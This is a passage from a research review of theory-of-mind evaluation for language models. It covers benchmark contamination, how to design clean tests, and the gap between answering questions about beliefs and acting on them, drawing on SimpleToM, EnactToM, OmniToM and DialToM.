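The newer models handle most of the changes well, and reasoning seems to help. Claude scored 100% with reasoning on and 70% with it off, excluding the two visibility changes that were hard for every model. In one of those two, a flower sits on a chest instead of in it. Claude called the story a "classic false belief task" in its reasoning summary and concluded that the owner would look on the chest. This looks like template exposure, since the familiar plot seems to have outweighed the detail that changes the answer.

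But the new story leaves out a sentence from Ullman's version, in which John looks around the room when he returns. Without it, a careful reader could also answer that the owner will first look where he left the flower. Some of the models' scores of zero may reflect this ambiguity. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness* suggests instead that the models can't picture the scene. Adding the missing sentence, and giving the same stories to people, would help separate these explanations.

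Another possible cause is a gap in common sense. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) changed the transparent-bag story one step at a time to find out where models go wrong. They concluded that models often failed to infer that someone who sees a transparent container recognizes what is in it. Such a model could understand false beliefs and still give the wrong answer.

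Newer models can also follow less familiar versions of the plot. In an experiment published in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), GPT-5 gave nearly 100% probability to the container where the character should expect the object, at every level of reasoning effort. GPT-4o sometimes chose the container that now stood where the correct one had been.

Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, examined the internals of Qwen2.5-14B for signs of memorized plots. They found components that track whether a representation differs from the current state of the world. The same pattern appeared in stories about outdated photographs, which involve no one's beliefs, and in tasks without natural language. This suggests that the model learned something more general than the Sally-Anne plot, though not necessarily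 anything specific to minds.

### Newly written tests and old ones

Models have not seen a new benchmark's items, at least at first. *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 8,513 items covering 46 task types. Average accuracy was close to 90% or 100% on most items of the types used in earlier benchmarks, but it varied much more on types new to such benchmarks, where many items fell below 60%.

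This gap doesn't measure contamination, because the new tasks may simply be harder. Some require imagining what another person sees from a different position. The high scores on familiar tasks are more informative, because Tong and colleagues rewrote the scenes for those tasks too. The models probably weren't recalling particular items, although they may have learned the templates. GPT-5.1 drafted many of the items and was one of the models tested, which could have favored it. Tong and colleagues have since made the data public, so later models may have been trained on it.

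Models still make errors about beliefs on other new tests. In *CoMMET* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro wrongly answered a question about whether a character thinks his mother knows he has changed his mind.

Re-running an old benchmark can show that scores have risen, but it can't separate better ability from earlier exposure to the questions. On the all-or-nothing score of the 2023 conversation benchmark FANToM, *Reasoning Promotes Robustness* lists 11.1% for GPT-4o, 37.9% for DeepSeek-R1 and 44.4% for OpenAI's o1-preview. In a 2026 re-run on 174 of FANToM's 870 sets of questions, GPT-5.5 scored 67.4%, compared with 87.5% for people in the original study. The re-run used a language model to mark the answers, which the original study did not, so part of the improvement over 2023 could come from the marking.

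### How to run a clean test

Programs generated the scenes in all three central benchmarks, so researchers can make new items that are very similar to the old ones:

1. Fix the model, the prompt and any hand-written rules before creating the new items.
2. Run the generator with a new random seed, which gives different scenes from the same process. For MMToM-QA, this means new goals, starting arrangements and searches, with the same mix of question types.
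3. Rename the people and objects, using ordinary names rather than letters so that common sense still applies.
4. Make a second version of each old item by changing one fact so that the other answer becomes correct, as in the counterfactual pairs used to find shortcuts.
5. Keep the answers private, as the creators of the language benchmark WinoGrande did for its test set.
6. Run the old and new items with the same settings, and give both sets to people. If people also do worse on the new items, those items are probably harder.

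Generating items from a new seed is a good check for memorized items but a weak check for the other kinds of exposure, because the new items have the same structure. A model that has learned the template will still do well, and *UserHarness*'s rules will still work to the extent that they follow from the definitions of the question types. Detecting these other kinds of exposure requires changing the situation itself, as Ullman did.

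Suppose that a model gets 240 of 300 old items right (80%) and 210 of 300 new ones (70%). The 95% margin on the difference is

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 300 + 0.7 × 0.3 / 300) ≈ 0.069

The drop is therefore 10 points, give or take 7, and is unlikely to be due to chance. With sets of this size, researchers would detect a true drop of 10 points about 80% of the time. They would detect a 7-point drop, the average on the reworded MMLU questions, only about half the time. To detect a 7-point drop 80% of the time, they would need about 575 items in each set.

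These figures apply to independent items. The margin grows to about 9 points with 4.5 questions per video and the moderate correlation assumed earlier, so it is better to ask only one question about each new video.

Even a 10-point drop can hide a lot of memorization, because a model would have got many of the remembered items right anyway. For example, a model that remembers a third of the old answers and gets 70% of everything else right by reasoning would score 80% on the old items and 70% on new ones. If it also repeats remembered answers when a changed fact has made them wrong, it would score about 47% on old items changed in this way.

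| Items | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Old | 80 |
| New | 70 |
| Old, with one fact changed to reverse the answer | 47 |

Accuracy drops 33 points on the reversed items, which equals the share of answers the model has memorized. If it had memorized only a tenth of them, the drop would be 10 points. But a model may also do badly on reversed items because it predicts a familiar plot, so researchers should reverse some of the new items too. If accuracy falls just as much on those, memorized answers can't be the cause.

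## Checking whether the ability carries over to action

A model that passes a clean test can still be a poor helper. Suppose a household robot watches James close the fridge, correctly answers that he wants wine, and then brings him an apple. MMToM-QA would not detect this fault because Jin and colleagues score only the model's answers.

### The argument that the benchmarks are broken

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models*, argue that most theory-of-mind benchmarks are misleading for this reason. They call the ability to predict or describe other agents *literal* theory of mind, and the ability to respond well to them *functional* theory of mind. Their argument runs as follows:

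1. Almost all theory-of-mind benchmarks for language models test the literal kind, by asking questions about other agents.
2. Psychologists can test people this way because a person who can predict what someone will do normally uses the prediction when deciding how to act.
3. Language models lack this consistency. A model's answer about another agent may have no connection with its own choice of action.
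4. When a model acts for itself, what matters is how well it chooses.
5. A high score for literal theory of mind is therefore poor evidence that a model is ready to act among other agents.

The argument depends mostly on step 3, which Riemer and colleagues tested with rock-paper-scissors. A model plays 100 rounds against an opponent that makes the same move every time. A win is worth 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. The measure of functional theory of mind is regret:

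regret = Σₜ (rₜ* − rₜ)

Here rₜ is the model's reward in round t, and rₜ* is the reward for the best response to this opponent. The best response always earns 1 and random play earns 0 on average, so random play has a regret of about 1 per round.

| Player | Opponent's moves predicted correctly (%) | Regret per round if it acted on its predictions | Actual regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8 | 0.048 | 0.971 |
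| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7 | 0.050 | 0.542 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled to 32B | 63.7 | 0.544 | 0.074 |
| Simple learning program | 97.4 | 0.039 | 0.083 |

Llama 2 predicted almost every move and still played about as badly as if it had chosen at random. The small reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 did the opposite, playing almost perfectly while predicting poorly. Prediction and action therefore came apart in both directions. (The reasoning model's good play did not extend to an opponent that responded to its moves. Its regret then rose to 0.906.)

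### What a failure to act means

The rock-paper-scissors results are weaker evidence about theory of mind than they seem. Riemer and colleagues also tested Llama 3 70B with the opponent's actual next move in the prompt, so it had nothing to predict. Its regret was still 0.238 per round, or 0.153 when the prompt stressed maximizing the reward. The simple program's regret was lower, at 0.083, although it had to learn the opponent's habit from scratch. The model's errors in this test therefore come from difficulty with the game or with the long record of past rounds, rather than with inferring what the opponent will do. The program succeeds by tracking moves and rewards, without representing what its opponent wants or believes.

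*Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) distinguishes more generally between matching people's behavior and matching the computation that produces it. The paper's example is the mirror test, in which touching a red dot on its own forehead shows that an animal recognizes itself. An engineer could build a robot that raises its arm to its forehead whenever it sees a red dot. The robot would pass without recognizing anything, and it would pass by acting, so replacing questions with actions doesn't solve the problem.

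Hu and colleagues want evaluations to target the computation, and cite AGENT and BigToM as good examples because both systematically vary the parts of an inverse-planning model. They also recommend that designers list a test's auxiliary demands, such as long contexts or physical reasoning, and add control conditions for them. Tests of action usually have more of these demands than tests that ask questions.

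That is a good reason to study the two abilities separately. If a robot brings James the wrong thing, asking it what he wants can help show whether it misunderstood him or went wrong afterwards. Riemer and colleagues accept that literal theory of mind is enough for some uses, in which the model offers insights and a person decides. Their objection counts against using a stated answer in place of a test of action, but not against asking the questions. The most informative experiments ask the model about a situation and also test how it acts in that same situation.

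### SimpleToM: knowing that Mary doesn't know

People attribute mental states without being asked, even to moving shapes. Hu and colleagues point out that language models often do so only when prompted. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models use what they can infer about a person when the question doesn't mention it.

Each of the 1,147 stories has two sentences. In one story, a can of Pringles contains moldy chips, and Mary picks it up in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model answers three separate questions: whether Mary is likely to be aware of the mold, whether she will pay for the chips or report the mold, and, if she paid, whether that was reasonable. The stories avoid words such as "sees" and "thinks", so the model has to infer that people can't see into a closed can.

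| Accuracy (%) | Is she aware? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |

Guessing would score 50% on each question, so GPT-4o's 15.3% suggests that it consistently judges Mary as if she knew about the mold. GPT-4 made a similar mistake on MMToM-QA's false-belief questions. It had already shown a milder form of the gap on BigToM, where it was better at stating a character's false belief than at predicting the resulting action.

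The first column probably overstates how well some models infer what the character knows. The main character is unaware in every story, so a model that always answers "no" to the first question scores 100%. Llama 3.2 1B scored 91.8% on that question, while the larger Llama 3.2 3B scored 62.1%. But the 1B model scored only 22.1% on what the character would do. Adding stories in which Mary can see the mold would separate models that infer what she knows from models that tend to answer "no".

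A reminder experiment is better evidence that the stronger models have the knowledge. Gu and colleagues put the awareness question and the model's own answer into the prompt before asking the other questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy rose from 67.0% to 96.9% on actions and from 24.9% to 84.1% on judgments. GPT-4o's rose from 49.5% to 82.8% on actions, but reached only 42.2% on judgments. The reminder also hints that awareness matters, which is part of what the model is meant to infer without help.

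Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped less. All three models Gu and colleagues tested this way still scored below 40% on judgments. In one story, Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox and a neighbor sees her carrying the box. GPT-4o predicted that the neighbor would keep away and call animal control. Its reasoning covered the danger of the snake at length but left out that the neighbor doesn't know about the snake.

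### EnactToM: household tasks with secrets

Even SimpleToM's harder questions ask about somebody else's behavior, whereas *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) makes the models act. Its 300 tasks take place in a simulated 3D home, where several agents have different private information, can enter different rooms, and may have only a few messages to send. For example, one agent might put a bowl on a table, and a second agent must confirm that the bowl is there. The second agent can do this only if it sees the bowl or hears about it, so the first has to notice what its partner doesn't know.

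The researchers write this kind of requirement as

K_A(K_B(φ))

where φ is a fact, such as the bowl being on the table, and K_B(φ) means that agent B knows it. The whole expression says that A knows that B knows. A task counts as complete when its physical goals are met. At the end, each agent also answers questions about what another agent knows.

| Single runs (%) | Standard tasks: completed | Standard tasks: knowledge questions | Hard tasks: completed | Hard tasks: knowledge questions |
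|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 39.2 | 27.5 | 6.7 | 63.3 |
| Gemini Flash | 42.5 | 27.5 | 4.2 | 42.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 3.3 | 44.2 |
| o3 | 12.5 | 34.2 | 5.0 | 52.5 |

Averaged over single attempts, the seven models scored 45.0% on the questions but completed only about 5% of the hard tasks. The headline result, that no model completed any hard task in all three attempts, uses a stricter standard for the tasks than for the questions.

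On the standard tasks, though, the two Gemini models did better at completing tasks than at answering questions, and GPT-5.4 did equally well at both. How the tasks were chosen may explain part of the difference. A coding agent writes new tasks using old ones as examples, and for the hard set 90% of the examples are tasks that models had failed to complete, compared with 80% for the standard set. Using more failed tasks as examples lowers the completion score without making the questions harder to the same degree. The sample is also small. The percentages and error margins imply that each model attempted 40 tasks from each set. A model that could reliably complete 5% of such tasks would complete none of 40 about 13% of the time.

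Juneja and colleagues include a control of the kind Hu and colleagues recommend. Before accepting a task, they run it with every agent's secrets revealed to all the others, and reject it if the agents still fail. This removes tasks that are physically too hard, but it doesn't isolate theory of mind as cleanly as they suggest. Agents that already share everything don't need to communicate, so the remaining difficulty includes planning messages and following through on them.

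The researchers traced 93% of a sample of failures to poor coordination, such as an agent waiting until its partner had acted on a wrong guess before telling it where an object was. Such an agent may not have realized that its partner lacked the information, or it may have realized this but not helped. *ToMAS* (2026) notes that capable models sometimes coordinate poorly even when helping has no downside for them, and treats this as a separate problem from failing to model a partner's knowledge.

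### Acting to produce a belief

*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) reverses the Sally-Anne task by having the model give Sally a false belief instead of watching her acquire one. The model can direct characters into and out of rooms, move objects, and change an object's state, but it can't persuade characters through conversation.

Suppose the goal is for Liam to believe the coffee machine is in the kitchen when it is really in the lobby. The model can send Liam into the kitchen while the machine is there, send him out, and then move the machine. Harder goals involve beliefs about beliefs or combine up to three such goals. The researchers created 120 goals and set each in five places, including a hospital and a wedding reception, making 600 tasks.

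GPT-5 completed about 80% of the tasks and was the only one of six models to beat the 40 human participants, who were recruited online. After passing two simple practice tasks, each participant did 15 tasks by dragging items on a screen, a different interface from the one the models used. The participants had less experience with the task than people whose job involves managing what others know. The participants' success varied less across settings than GPT-5's did.

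Every task has a matching question-and-answer version. The model reads a story in which the goal comes about and answers questions about each belief and fact involved. It passes only if it gets all of them right. These are the results for the 440 tasks that involve false beliefs, calculated from the researchers' counts:

| Model | Passed by answering (%) | Passed by acting (%) | Acting, where its answers were right (%) | Acting, where its answers were wrong (%) |
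|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.1 | 33.6 | 35.7 | 22.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 80.9 | 36.4 | 37.6 | 31.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.7 | 47.5 | 51.5 | 30.6 |
| GPT-5 | 76.8 | 79.5 | 81.7 | 72.5 |

A benchmark made only of the questions would have ranked these four models in the reverse order of their ability to act. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best at answering and the worst at acting, and GPT-5 was the reverse. GPT-5's wrong answers also did little to predict which tasks it would fail, since it still completed 72.5% of the tasks whose questions it had got wrong.

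Slater and colleagues don't know why GPT-5 differs, but suggest that training models as agents may make them better at problems presented as actions. The action version may also be easier, because the model can choose the simplest sequence of events that produces the belief instead of having to follow a given story. Either way, GPT-5's result is evidence against the idea that acting on a belief is always harder than stating it.

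The characters in these tasks have no goals and go wherever the model sends them, so the model never has to infer what they want. Slater and colleagues say that their results give no insight into tasks about desires or intentions.

### Writing out the beliefs, or looking for them inside

A model can also answer correctly without fully understanding a situation. *OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who puts a ball in a box and moves it to a basket after Bob leaves. A model may correctly answer that Bob will look in the box, but wrongly attribute to Bob the belief that Alice thinks the ball is in the basket. That mistake could matter if the model had to predict what Bob would say to Alice.

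In OmniToM, a model writes out the relevant beliefs of everyone in a story. It then labels beliefs by seven properties, including whether they are true, who has access to the information, and how the person acquired them. The benchmark has 895 stories from *ToMBench* and 22,343 labeled beliefs. The best labeling accuracy was 85.95%. Writing out the beliefs was harder, with a top F1 score of 61.63%. F1 combines the share of the model's beliefs that are in the answer key with the share of the key's beliefs that the model found. Models had particular trouble working out which facts each person knew.

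The best model's score of 61.63% shouldn't be taken as the share of beliefs it understood, because a model can lose points for leaving out a belief that it would have stated correctly if asked, or for including a reasonable one that isn't in the answer key. Bawatneh and colleagues compared candidate models with human annotations of 21 stories and chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write the answer key for the full benchmark. The labels cover desires and intentions as well as beliefs about objects, so the format could record a goal and a belief together, but it would still test whether a model can state them.

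In probing, researchers record the numbers inside a model as it reads a story and check whether those numbers predict a character's belief, so they don't have to rely on what the model states. Hu and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Jamali and colleagues, which found that language models' internal representations carried information about true and false beliefs. The study used stories from an experiment that recorded single neurons in people. Its finding fits with Sahin and colleagues' later work on the internals of Qwen2.5-14B.

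Finding a representation of an agent's belief inside a model doesn't show that the model acts on it. To test that, researchers would have to change the representation, for example from "Bob thinks it's in the box" to "Bob thinks it's in the basket", and see whether the model's behavior toward Bob changes accordingly. For joint inference, they would need to find representations of both an agent's goal and his belief. Evidence like James closing the fridge should then shift both, as it did in the wine example.

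### Which tests involve goals

| Test | What the model has to infer or use | Bearing on joint inference |
|---|---|---|
| Rock-paper-scissors | the opponent's next move | none |
| SimpleToM | what a person knows | belief alone; the story relies on ordinary wants, such as not buying moldy food |
| EnactToM, cooperative tasks | what a partner knows | belief alone; the agents share a goal |
| EnactToM, mixed-motive tasks | what a partner knows and may privately want | some, but the questions cover only knowledge |
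| Producing beliefs | how events change beliefs | belief alone |
| OmniToM | each person's beliefs, including some about intentions | some, but only in words |
| DialToM | beliefs, desires and intentions | uses them together, after the test supplies them |

*DialToM* (Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the step from a combined belief and goal to behavior. It uses real conversations from counseling, emotional support and persuasion. In one task, a model reads part of a conversation and identifies a speaker's belief, desire, intention, emotion, knowledge or trust. In the other, the model sees only a profile of these mental states and picks which of four continuations of the conversation fits.

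Most of the 14 models scored at least 80% on the first task, but scored near or below the 25% expected from guessing on the second. Gemini 3 Pro scored about 83% on the second task, so the step is possible for a language model. Weaker models scored up to 76 points higher when Yadav and colleagues gave them Gemini's reasoning, although that reasoning may have led them to Gemini's answer. Models without built-in reasoning had to answer immediately, which may explain some of the low scores.

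The items themselves are another possible cause. Human checkers often disagreed about the right continuation, and the researchers kept only 54.3% of the items. A professional expert then correctly answered all 20 items in a sample of those kept, which shows that those 20 are solvable but is little evidence of how most people would do. DialToM also tests each mental state separately and then gives the model the whole profile, so no model has to infer a belief and a desire together and act on both.

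### Using an inferred goal to help

Helping someone requires inferring their mental states from their behavior and then choosing a useful action. *Watch-And-Help* tests much of this by having an AI watch a demonstration of a task and then help with the same task. But the demonstration shows the whole task, so the goal is easier to identify than Mary's or James's, and the test isn't designed around mistaken beliefs.

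A helper also needs to know how sure it is. Suppose that fetching the right object saves James one minute and fetching the wrong one costs him three. If p is the probability that the helper has the right object in mind, the expected saving in minutes is

p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

This is positive only if p is above 75%. BIP-ALM's estimate implied a 57% chance that Karen wanted a salmon, which earned full credit but would not justify fetching one. Riemer and colleagues make the related point that some prediction errors affect decisions much more than others. A system such as *AutoToM*, which computes a probability for each explanation, at least gives a helper the number it needs if the probabilities are accurate.

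To test joint inference through action, a designer could let the helper send James a short message and deduct points for messages he doesn't need. The best action then depends on both his goal and his belief.

| James wants | Does he know where it is? | Best action |
|---|---|---|
| wine | yes | say nothing |
| wine | no | tell him the wine is in the cabinet |
| an apple | yes | say nothing |
| an apple | no | tell him the apples are in the fridge |

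If the four cases are equally common, a helper that works out only what he wants, and always tells him where it is, gets half of them right. A helper that works out only whether he knows where to look, and guesses which object to mention when he doesn't, gets three-quarters right on average. Only a score clearly above 75% would be evidence that a model had inferred both.

The designer could run the same cases again with James's goal and belief stated outright, as Riemer and colleagues did when they revealed the opponent's next move. If the helper still sent the wrong message, it would be failing to choose the right action, but if it sent the right message only with this information, it would be failing to infer what James wanted and believed.
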